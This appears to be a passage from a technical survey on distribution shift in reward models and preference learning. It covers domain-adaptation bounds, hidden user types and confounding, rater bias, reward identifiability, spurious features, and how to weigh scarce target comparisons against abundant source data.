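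Even the repaired bound depends on the distance between inputs, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between learned features. The bound would apply to those features only if the true reward were the same smooth function of them in both settings, and alignment can make that false. A smaller W₁ also doesn't necessarily tighten the bound, because halving every feature halves W₁ but doubles the K required for the reward model to produce the same scores. DIAL's smoothness penalty does not limit K, because it applies to the network that estimates the distance and not to the reward scores.

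### Perfect alignment with errors that sum to 1

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case where alignment ruins a problem that was solvable before. The source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The correct answer is 1 for numbers between −½ and 1½ and 0 otherwise, so a single interval rule is perfect in both settings. The feature map adds 1 to negative numbers and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both settings are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the answer 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. At every value of the feature, any rule is wrong in exactly one setting, so

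ε_S + ε_T = 1.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a user most likes replies of about 150 words and likes them less the further they are from that length. Coding answers run from 0 to 100 words and letters from 200 to 300, so the user picks the longer of two coding answers and the shorter of two letters. One reward function, which peaks at 150 words, explains every choice, so λ = 0 for a class that contains it. Now suppose the reward model's only input is a reply's length above the minimum for its setting. This feature runs from 0 to 100 in both settings and is perfectly aligned. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from the coding answers makes no errors there but picks the wrong letter every time. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, with λ = 1 for the rules that use this feature, but the developers see only a source error of 0 and a distance of 0.

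Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure among the limitations of DIAL. In their toy task, a model must pick the item that does not belong in a list. If the source lists contain fruits and one vegetable, and the target lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the model can align the two settings and learn to choose whatever is "not fruit". This rule is correct for every source list but wrong for every target list. They suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

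Zhao and colleagues also offer a bound without λ. They replace it with the average difference between the true source and target answers, computed in whichever setting gives the smaller average. On the aligned features of the counterexample this term is 1, so the bound correctly does not guarantee a small target error. Under covariate shift the term is 0, and they conclude that a small distance and a small source error are then sufficient. This conclusion requires the class to contain the true answer function, a condition their statement omits, because the lemma behind the bound covers only members of the class. The conclusion fails in the shared-weight model, where the user's answers are the same in both settings, the distance is 0 and the source error is 0.1, but the target error is 0.9.

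### The lower bound and the order of the options

Zhao and colleagues extend the counterexample to a lower bound for any method that uses aligned features. Let D_Y be the distance between the answer frequencies in the two settings and D_Z the distance between the feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. If D_Y is at least D_Z, then

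ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

When the features align perfectly, any rule based on them predicts each answer at the same rate in both settings. If the correct answer is 1 in 90% of source cases and 10% of target cases, the rate at which the rule predicts 1 must differ from the correct rates by a total of at least 0.8, so its error rates in the two settings sum to at least 0.8. The formula gives a weaker lower bound of 0.27, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always the tightest possible.

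For comparisons, answer 1 means only that the person chose the option listed first. If the developers randomize the order within each pair, as they usually should, both answers have a frequency of ½ in both settings. D_Y and the lower bound are then both 0, however much the user's preferences differ between settings. Randomizing does not affect the counterexample, because its two answers are already equally frequent. Zhao and colleagues note that their formula gives 0 there even though the errors sum to 1.

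When the order within each pair is randomized, no argument from answer frequencies could give a better lower bound, because a record of which option the user prefers is always both aligned and free of error. That feature is hard to find because it depends on the target answers. Listing the options in a meaningful order can make the lower bound informative again. In the 150-word example, if the longer reply always comes first, answer 1 is always correct for code and never for letters, so D_Y is 1 and the errors must sum to at least 0.5. But developers would have to know some target answers to discover this.

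### Lost information and support

Johansson and colleagues explain how aligned features can turn covariate shift into conditional shift. Let z be the features of x. The probability of an answer given z is an average of P(y | x) over all the inputs that share those features, weighted by how common each input is in the setting, so the average can differ between settings. In the 150-word example, the feature value 50 stands for a 50-word reply in code and a 250-word reply in letters. The two averages agree for every possible pair of distributions only if the feature map is invertible, meaning it loses no information.

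Another of their examples has a perfect aligned feature, but no method can reliably find it. Translated into preferences, it extends the earlier case in which every coding pair compares a brief, casual reply with a long, formal one. The user cares only about brevity, and every pair of letters compares a brief, formal letter with a long, casual one. The differences in brevity and formality are both aligned across the settings, and either one predicts every coding answer. But a model that has learned "less formal is better" gets every pair of letters wrong, while a model that uses brevity gets them all right.

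Johansson and colleagues also argue that alignment demands too much. Under covariate shift, overlap is enough, whatever the proportions. They propose a bound with three terms:

target loss ≤ weighted source loss + M × (lack of support) + η.

The first term uses importance weights where the source probability is above a chosen threshold and a weight of 1 elsewhere. The second is the largest possible loss, M, multiplied by how much more probability the target has than the source in the region below the threshold. The third, η, is the extra target loss caused by information missing from the features, and developers cannot observe it. In the running example, each kind of pair makes up at least 10% of the coding data. With a threshold of 0.1 and features that keep brevity and formality separate, the last two terms are 0 and the first equals the target loss. The distance term in the older bound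 was 0.8 for the same data.

Their experiment with images of handwritten digits supports this argument. They trained a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source from target, and removed more and more digits from the target. The source still covered everything in the target, so training on the source alone should have worked well, but the adversarial model's target error rose steadily as digits were removed. Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three digit data sets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while source accuracy kept improving. For comparisons, a kind of pair that is common in one setting and rare in the other corresponds to a missing digit.

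Johansson and colleagues then kept the learned features fixed and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. It was almost as accurate as a model trained entirely on the target, so the features had kept the information needed for the target, and the error came from the rule learned from the source. Similarly, in the 150-word example, a rule based on the same feature, "shorter is better", would be perfect for letters. In such cases, a few target comparisons could correct the model without new features.

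### How far the impossibility results reach

These examples belong to a wider set of negative results. According to Johansson and colleagues' summary, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved in 2010 that covariate shift and a small d_HΔH together do not determine the target answers. For example, the user who likes 150 words and one who always prefers the longer reply give identical answers about code, and their unlabelled letters can be identical too, so every method must produce the same model for both. The two users disagree about every pair of letters, so the model's errors for them sum to 1. A small λ does not solve this either, because if the class contains both users' rules, λ is 0 for each user but the distance term is 1.

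Ben-David and Urner published a further result in 2012 for cases where the source does cover the target. It holds even if no comparison is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source. With N possible inputs, no method can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the total number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples is below

√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) N] − 2.

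For a trillion possible comparisons and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 775,000 examples.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, dispute the common reading of the 2012 result, that adaptation is hard in general. The proof relies on a problem in which the answer to one input reveals nothing about the answer to another. Pagnoni and colleagues show that this problem is hard even when source and target are identical, so the shift is not what makes it hard. For problems that are learnable without a shift, they use a simple inequality. If no input is more than w times as likely in the target as in the source, then

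target error ≤ w × source error.

To get a target error of 0.09 in the running example, where w = 9, developers need a source error of 0.01. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that a learnable problem stays learnable but needs more data. The increase is polynomial in w, which they concede can still mean orders of magnitude more.

Their argument is sound for the cases it covers, but preference data often fall outside them. It assumes that more data can bring the source error close to zero, which is impossible if the reward model is misspecified. It also requires a finite w. In the 150-word example, every letter is longer than every coding answer, so w is infinite and the 2010 result applies in full.

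## Theory: when the same comparison gets a different answer

Importance weighting and aligned features both require the answer to a given comparison to stay the same between source and target. This can fail even if nobody changes their mind, because people's answers depend on things the system does not record. Let c stand for all of those things, such as the user's profession, the purpose of a reply or how tired the person is. The answer probability in the data is an average over c:

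P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

The factor P(y | x, c) describes what people prefer in given circumstances, and P(c | x) describes who is answering and in which circumstances. A change in either can cause conditional shift.

### A changed mix of users

Suppose every comparison offers a short and a long answer. Users of type A prefer the short one with probability 0.9, and users of type B with probability 0.2. Type A makes up 80% of users in the source and 40% in the target, so the short answer wins this often:

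Source: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Target: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The majority answer has reversed, and more source data would only make the estimate of 0.76 more precise.

If the system records each user's type, importance weights repair this. Type A gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and type B a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the weighted share is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48.

This reweighting halves the effective sample size. Weights based only on the situation and options, x, cannot change the short answer's share among comparisons with the same x. They give all of those comparisons the same weight, whichever type of user answered, so the share stays at 0.76.

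A model that takes the type as an input can serve each type separately, but only if the type changes how features of the replies affect their scores. A bonus that depends only on the type is added to both replies' scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the same point about tasks. The ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing, so the effect of conciseness on the score has to depend on the task.

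Leaving out the type makes predictions worse even without a shift. In the source, the best prediction without types (0.76 for everyone) has a log loss of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for the best prediction with types. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) model preferences as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose shares depend on the request. They state that any single reward model has an irreducible error, which grows with the variance between the types' average probabilities. But their formula averages each type's probability over pairs of replies. If the assistant draws both replies independently, as in their setup, this average is 0.5 for every type, so the variance is 0. The calculation above avoids this problem by holding the pair fixed.

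### Who asks which questions

The mix of users can also differ from one request to the next. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask more niche questions than other users and also prefer more technical replies. Suppose experts prefer the technical reply with probability 0.9 and other users with probability 0.2, whatever the topic. If experts ask 80% of the niche questions and 10% of the ordinary ones, users will prefer the technical reply 76% of the time on niche questions and 27% on ordinary ones. A reward model would learn to favor technical replies on niche topics, although the topic affects neither group's preferences. When patients start asking niche questions, the model will favor replies written for doctors.

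In causal inference, an unrecorded variable that affects both the situation and the answer is a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that confounding arises easily when the people who judge the replies also write the requests. Assigning requests to raters at random breaks the link between topic and expertise. But the average answer would still depend on the share of experts among the raters, so the result may not hold for a different population.

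Hidden types can make a learned ranking depend on which options the source included. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of winning against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for each option.

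Suppose 60% of users rank a short letter above a full one and a full one above a padded one. The other 40% rank the full letter first, the padded one second and the short one last. If the source contains all three letters, they win this often on average:

Short: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

Full: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

Padded: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

The model therefore ranks the full letter first. If the target offers only the short and the full letter, 60% of users will disagree with this ranking. The probability for each pair is the same in both settings, so this is covariate shift. The model is also misspecified, because no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. Importance weights help here because they remove the comparisons with the padded letter, and the short letter then gets the higher score.

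### Recovering a hidden mix

Developers sometimes know the users' types in the source, perhaps from a survey, but not in the target. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, show how to estimate the new mix from a proxy, a recorded variable that is related to the hidden one. They study contextual bandits, in which an agent sees some information, chooses an option and learns the reward of that option only. Let z be the hidden type, w the proxy and a the option. For the target setting, their formula is

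P_T(reward | w, a) = Σ_z P_S(reward | z, a) × P_T(z | w).

The source supplies the first factor. The second requires the target mix, which follows from the share of target users who have the proxy. For two types and a yes-or-no proxy,

P_T(type A) = [P_T(w) − P_S(w | B)] / [P_S(w | A) − P_S(w | B)].

Suppose 70% of type A's requests are under 20 words long, and 30% of type B's. If 46% of the unlabelled target requests are that short, the share of type A is

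(0.46 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.4.

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each type for short and for long requests:

| User's request | Prefers short answer, source | Prefers short answer, target |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 words | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 20 words or more | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Without the correction, the system would give short answers to users who write long requests, and most of them would now prefer long answers.

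The calculation assumes that the source records the type, that each type has the same preferences in both settings, and that each type is as likely to show the proxy in one setting as in the other. Moving from code to letters could easily break the last assumption. If everyone writes longer requests for letters, so that only 60% of type A's requests and 20% of type B's are under 20 words, the observed share is 36%. The formula then puts type A at 15% instead of 40% and predicts that users prefer the short answer 31% of the time instead of 48%. Developers can detect such an error from unlabelled data only if the observed share is below 30% or above 70%, which no mix of the two types could produce if the last assumption held.

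A weak proxy also makes the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 target requests, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.016. Dividing by 0.4 gives a standard error of 0.04 for the share of type A. If the proxy rates were 55% and 45%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error 0.16.

Deng and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with two types, 1,000 source examples and four changes in the mix. Agents that reused the source relation between proxy and reward did worse than the same algorithms without source data, which is negative transfer. The corrected agent avoided this but did not do significantly better than one that learned from scratch. In harder tests with medical measurements or images of digits as the proxy, a neural-network version learned faster than both alternatives. That version also trained on rewards from the target, so its results are not evidence for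 adaptation without feedback. With images, it did not reliably recover the hidden distribution, and in one of the two settings its estimate stayed closer to the source than to the target.

Other methods do not require the source data to include the type. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) proves that source data with a proxy and a "concept", together with unlabelled target data, can determine the best target predictor. A concept is a variable through which the input affects the answer. When a user compares letters, it might be their rating of how clear each letter is. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) also covers the case without a concept, but then requires data from several source settings. Both methods still assume that any change in distribution between source and target results from a change in the hidden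 variable's distribution.

### Why logs alone do not determine the types

Without a proxy or further assumptions, a 76% win rate for a short answer could come from an 80/20 mix of types A and B or from identical users who each choose it with probability 0.76. After a change in the mix, the win rate would fall to 48% under the first explanation but stay at 76% under the second.

Several answers from each user can distinguish identical users from a mix of two types. If everyone were identical, 58% of users would pick the short answer in two such comparisons out of two. With the two types, 66% would. Three answers per user are enough in principle to determine each type's share of users and its probability of picking the short answer, if a user's answers are independent given their type. Developers who delete user identifiers lose this information even if they keep every answer.

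Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove a more general result for recommender systems. They divide a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with an unobserved environment. Different divisions can produce the same distribution of clicks or purchases, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Their method, CILER, narrows the possible divisions by assuming that the environment's distribution, given the user's recorded features, belongs to a particular family, and that the environment affects preferences through a polynomial. The features must also vary enough between users.

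On three data sets, CILER beat thirteen other methods on all twelve measures of ranking under a shift, by up to 25.6% over the strongest. However, Wang and colleagues assume that only the distribution of recorded user features changes, while the distribution of environments given those features stays fixed. P(c | x) is then constant, and this is a covariate shift. The method would handle a change in the mix from 80/20 to 40/60 if the recorded features accounted for it, for instance because more lawyers had joined, but not if the mix changed among users with identical records.

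### Changes in how raters judge

Source comparisons often come from paid raters, whose answers depend on their instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss a public data set from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, while others chose the reply that better avoided assisting with a harmful request. Once developers merge the two sets of comparisons, the instruction becomes hidden context.

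Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. On this data set, their method detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels showing which part each comparison came from. Ranking replies by a cautious estimate from each distribution also made the reward model much less likely to favor replies to jailbreaks, which are requests meant to get around an assistant's safety training.

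A rater's state could have a similar effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), c is that state, including mood and attention, under current working conditions. These states act as noise if they vary independently and leave the average answer unchanged, and more data then reduce their influence. But if working conditions consistently shift answers in one direction, adding raters does not remove the bias.

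Suppose rested raters prefer the more reassuring of two replies with probability 0.45, and strained raters with probability 0.65. The reassuring reply wins 47% of the time if 10% of raters are strained, and 57% of the time if 60% are. A reward model trained on answers from the 60% strained pool would favor reassurance, even though rested raters choose the other reply more often.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same errors, which reduces the effective sample size. If the answers of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, n answers to the same comparison give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.01, 1,000 answers give as much information as about 91 independent ones, and adding raters cannot raise this number above 100.

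Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they don't report a measured effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and the labelling of harmful material, with less about people who rank ordinary replies. Available data sets also rarely include the information a test would need, such as raters' workload or earlier exposure to distressing material. A company that controls its own labelling could give raters the same comparison under different conditions and see whether their answers change.

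### Changes in preference

In other cases, P(y | x, c) itself changes. Suppose the mix stays at 80/20, but type A's probability of preferring the short answer falls from 0.9 to 0.55:

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48.

The average is the same as after the move to a 40/60 mix, so we cannot tell from it which of the two changes occurred, even though they need different remedies. Here the mix has not changed, so if types are recorded, both types have a weight of 1 and the weighted model still predicts 0.76. The source data contain no evidence of type A's new preference, so only new answers can correct the model. If the change reverses people's choices, the joint error λ is large.

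Recording more about the situation does not help either. Recording each letter's recipient cannot show that someone who used to want formal letters to clients now wants informal ones.

Behaviour logs are weak evidence of a change in preference. Wang and colleagues show that choices among categories on Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform, differed between the training and deployment periods, and they attribute this to changes in users' context. Changes in prices, availability or the mix of customers could produce a similar pattern. The same problem applies to purchase records in which a person's tastes appear to vary between product categories.

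### When the source data leave the reward open

A learned reward can also fail in a new setting when the true preference has not changed, because the source data never determined it. This matters especially for agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a coding assistant can apply a change immediately or ask the user first. Asking has a reward of 0. Of the changes applied immediately, 90% succeed and 10% go wrong. The user values a success at +1 and a failure at −3, so the expected reward of acting immediately is

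0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

A user who values a success at 0.67 and does not mind failures has the same expected reward, 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6. If the assistant sees only how often the user lets it act without asking, it cannot tell these users apart. Now suppose the assistant sends letters, and half of those sent without asking go wrong:

First user: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1

Second user: 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0 = +0.33

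The first user wants the assistant to ask, and the second does not.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result for data that depend on the reward only through each action's expected total reward. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the settings, then for any expected reward in the target, some reward function gives the action that value and still fits the source data perfectly. In the example, the source gives one equation for two unknowns, the values of success and failure. The target's different probabilities give a second equation, and the two can be solved together whatever expected reward is chosen for the target.

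Data from a second source setting can remove the ambiguity. If the user's behaviour also shows an expected reward of −0.2 when 70% of changes succeed, the only values that fit both settings are +1 for a success and −3 for a failure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work in which data from several environments reduced the ambiguity. It also warns that any such inference relies on a model of how people's preferences produce their behaviour, and that these models are never entirely correct.

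Comparisons can be much more informative than observed behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data determine the reward of every step except those that are impossible in the source, provided the user compares sequences of events, including their outcomes, and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the user would compare a successful change directly with one that went wrong. The proof requires very flexible comparisons, such as one between a single event and no event. It also depends on the exact form of the noise, because the strength of a preference is inferred from how often the user departs from their usual choice. Error-free comparisons would only rank the sequences, which is not enough to weigh a likely success against an unlikely failure.

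The impossibility result does not apply if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, not the outcome. It therefore matters little for ranking finished replies to a request, but it does matter for assistants that send messages or make purchases based on preferences learned from the user's past behaviour.

### Features that merely accompanied the preferred option

More often, the source contains some information about the right preference, but the model relies on a feature that happened to go with it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made an early systematic study of this failure. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour and then trained robots to maximize the learned reward:

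| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. Moving the spoon behind the person's head therefore scored better than feeding them. The test comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training data, so they did not reveal the error. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed behaviour higher than that of a robot trained on the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, improved the results considerably.

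The same problem can occur with text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that requests about work tend to get formal replies, so the effects of topic and tone are hard to separate. They show that a model can generalize to unseen text if a set of underlying features explains the preferences and every combination of those features can occur in the source. The texts themselves need not overlap. A developer could meet the condition on feature combinations by having the assistant also write informal replies to work requests.

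Another remedy is to ask people for reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns from comparisons between a large red box and a small blue one. The comparisons do not show whether the user cares about size or color, but the reason "because the box is larger" does.

Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector ψ. A second network turns the robot's behaviour into a vector φ, which the method splits into a part along ψ and a remainder:

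φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder.

Training makes the part along ψ explain the user's choice. The stricter version of the method adds a penalty that pushes the two options towards equal scores on the remainder. If color is part of the remainder, it can no longer explain why the user chose the red box.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which the larger cube always had one color during training and the other color in the test. Compared with a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons, the stricter version raised test accuracy from 60% to 82% for picking up a cube and from 82% to 94% for placing one. With four training tasks, it did as well or better on three, but on the fourth it reached 86%, against 91% without reasons. When the input was an image, models trained on a single task without reasons were right only 17% of the time for picking and 5% for pulling, so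 they were mostly following color. Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78% on the picking task.

The reasons also helped with a new task. Accuracy on a fourth task, after training on three others, was 66% with the stricter version and 55% without reasons. But a program generated all the choices and reasons from the known reward, so every reason was relevant and none was a rationalization. Real users may not know why they preferred something, and a true reason for a choice about code may not apply to letters.

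### What unlabelled data can reveal

To find features that the source left unresolved, developers can train several reward models that fit the source comparisons equally well and count how often they disagree about unlabelled target pairs. For example, if brevity and informality always go together in code, a model that relies on brevity and one that relies on informality will disagree only about the letters. The disagreement shows which pairs need a human answer, but not which model is right.

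Like the comparison of weighted and unweighted fits, this test cannot detect a change in preference. The information available differs from case to case:

| Cause of failure | What unlabelled target data can show | What target answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mix of users | The new mix, if a proxy's link to the types is unchanged | Whether the corrected predictions hold |
| Biased raters in the source | Nothing about the bias | Whether users agree with the raters |
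| Changed preference | Nothing about the change | The new preference |
| Changed outcomes of actions | The new outcome probabilities, if the log includes outcomes | How much users value each outcome |
| Accidental correlation | That the features no longer occur together | Which feature matters |

Developers can detect a large change from few answers. If the short answer's true share has fallen from 0.76 to 0.48, then 50 randomly chosen target comparisons will contain about 24 choices of the short answer instead of 38, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4. But a 40/60 mix of unchanged users and an 80/20 mix in which type A's taste has changed would both produce about 24 such choices. To find out which has happened, developers must also record each user's type or collect several answers from each user.

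## Theory: what a few new comparisons can correct

Developers usually have many comparisons from the source setting but only a few from the target setting, so they must decide how far the new comparisons should override the old ones.

### The break-even point

Take a single preference, such as the weight on formality, and let δ be the difference between its source and target values. Every comparison offers two replies that differ by one unit of formality. An estimate of the weight from n target comparisons has a variance of about

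1 / (n × p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the user picks the more formal reply. For a nearly indifferent user, p is close to 0.5 and the variance is about 4/n.

Suppose the source data set is so large that it gives the source weight exactly. Using that weight in the target setting produces a squared error of δ², which further source data cannot reduce. The target comparisons alone do equally well when

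4/n = δ², or n = 4/δ².

If δ is 0.5, which moves an indifferent user's probability from 0.50 to 0.62, the break-even point is 16 comparisons. If δ is 0.2 (0.50 to 0.55), it is 100. Both figures are slightly too low because 4/n understates the variance in small samples. The break-even point also rises with the strength of the preference. For a user who picks the less formal reply 95% of the time, the variance is about 21/n, so the break-even point for a δ of 0.5 is 84 comparisons. A smaller source data set lowers the break-even point slightly. With 100 source comparisons from a nearly indifferent user, the source error is 0.25 + 4/100 = 0.29, so the break-even point is 14 target comparisons.

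### The best mixture

Developers can also average the two estimates. If the source estimate has share v and the target estimate has share 1 − v, the expected squared error is

v²δ² + (1 − v)² × 4/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best share and its error:

v = 4 / (4 + nδ²)

error = 4 / (n + 4/δ²).

The source therefore counts as 4/δ² extra target comparisons, even if it contains millions of comparisons. With δ = 0.5 and 16 target comparisons, the source and target estimates each get half the weight, and the error is 0.125, half that of either estimate alone.

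The formula requires δ, which the developers don't know. If they put a guess δ₀ in its place, the mixture beats the target data alone only while

δ² < 4/n + 2δ₀².

Beyond that point, negative transfer occurs. The table shows the squared errors for 16 target comparisons when the developers guess 0.2 and so give the source a share of 0.86.

| True δ | Source only | Target only | Mixture with δ₀ = 0.2 | Best mixture |
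|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The target comparisons provide little information about δ. With 16 of them, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.5, so a true shift of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from no shift.

### Why δ cannot be assumed away

The same problem arises in bandits, where a system learns only the reward of the option it chose. In *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a system that starts with old records, though the options' average rewards may have shifted since. They cite earlier proofs that, without prior knowledge of the shift, no method can do better in every case than one that ignores the records. Their algorithm therefore requires an upper limit on how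 far each option's average reward may have shifted.

The algorithm scores each option by the median of three numbers: the average of the new rewards, a random draw that reflects the uncertainty in the new data, and a random draw based on the old and new data together, raised to allow for a possible shift. If the old data are badly wrong, the third number tends to be an outlier, so the median is one of the other two. In the regret bound, each old record of an inferior option counts as 1 − 3ω/Δ of a new one, where Δ is how far the option falls short of the best one and ω measures the discrepancy between old and new rewards. If Δ is 0.3, an old record counts as half a new one when the discrepancy is 0.05 and as nothing when it is 0.1.

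Bayesian methods express the assumption about δ as a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. If this prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the Bayesian estimate is the mixture above with τ in place of δ. If τ is 0, the source weight never changes, whatever the user answers later.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2021) analyse predictions of this type in *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning*, for cases where source and target share some parameters. Their upper bound on the expected regret is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the target data would add about the parameters beyond what the source data provide. They also show that an unsuitable prior leads to negative transfer.

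A rough calculation illustrates both results. Suppose the prior for the formality weight has a standard deviation of 1. Learning the weight from n target comparisons then adds an average total of about ½ ln(1 + n/4) to the log loss, or 0.80 for 16 comparisons. If the two settings share the weight and 1,000 source comparisons have already measured it, the added loss falls to 0.008. But if the developers wrongly treat the weight as shared and δ is 0.5, each target comparison adds about 0.03. Over 16 comparisons the total is about 0.5, which is still lower than the loss from learning without source data, but it becomes higher after roughly 40. Moving the pooled estimate much would take hundreds of target comparisons.

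Developers may be able to estimate a typical δ from earlier users who answered questions in both settings. That estimate gives a reasonable τ for the population, but it does not protect a user whose preferences changed much more than most.

### Pooling the data and correcting the result

Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Preferences*, build the mixture into a Bradley–Terry model. They want to rank objects on one attribute, such as overall preference for a food, with help from comparisons on others, such as taste or smell. The method first fits one set of scores, û, to all the data together. It then chooses the final scores r that minimize

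L(r) + (λ/2) × ‖r − û‖²,

where L is the log loss on the target comparisons only. With λ = 0 the source data have no effect, and as λ grows the result approaches the pooled scores. For a single weight with an exact source estimate and an average loss L, the best λ is 1/(nδ²), so choosing the penalty also amounts to assuming a size for the shift.

Some sources may be too different to use. Hermes and colleagues divide the target comparisons into three parts, fit the model to two of them with and without a given source, and measure the loss on the third. They accept the source if it raises the average loss by no more than a set tolerance. This check is sensible, but it relies on the same scarce comparisons. With fifteen target comparisons, each part has only five, which is enough to detect a very bad source but not a moderately bad one. The paper's error bounds assume that the developers already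 know which sources are useful.

A source can also be useful when its scores are far from the target's. Suppose a user's formality weight is −1 for code and +1 for letters. Then δ is 2, and the mixture formula treats the whole source as worth a single target comparison. But if the developers reversed every coding answer, the source would give the letter weight exactly. Hermes and colleagues suggest reversing each rejected source and testing it again, though their theory does not cover this step.

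Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, start with several existing reward models of unknown quality and use new feedback to measure how useful each one is. They train an assistant with a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behaviour. The higher an assistant's reward after this penalty, the less it underweights the replies an ideal assistant would choose. The practical version of their algorithm therefore tests the assistants trained with each reward model by how often their replies win new comparisons, and collects further data with the most successful one.

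The early gain depends on at least one of the old reward models being good, so it is consistent with the lower bounds that Li and colleagues cite. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the penalty β gets smaller. One factor in it is about 9 if the range of possible rewards equals β, but about 485 million if the range is ten times β.

### What source answers are worth when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift δ is 0, but target answers can still help where the source has few similar comparisons. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this scarcity with a transfer exponent γ. Draw a ball of radius r around a typical target comparison. The exponent is the smallest γ for which

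source probability of the ball ≥ C × r^γ × target probability of the ball

for some positive constant C and every radius (with r as a fraction of the largest possible distance). If no comparison is more than nine times as likely in the target as in the source, C = 1/9 and γ = 0. If the source never comes near some of the target comparisons, γ is infinite.

γ takes intermediate values when the target lies within the source but has fewer dimensions. For example, each pair of replies can be described by its differences in brevity and formality. The source might be coding pairs, which vary in both, and the target letter pairs, which vary only in formality because every letter has the same length. The source then fills a plane and the target a line within it, so γ = 2 − 1 = 1. If the source and target are swapped, γ is infinite, because comparing letters of equal length gives no information about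 brevity.

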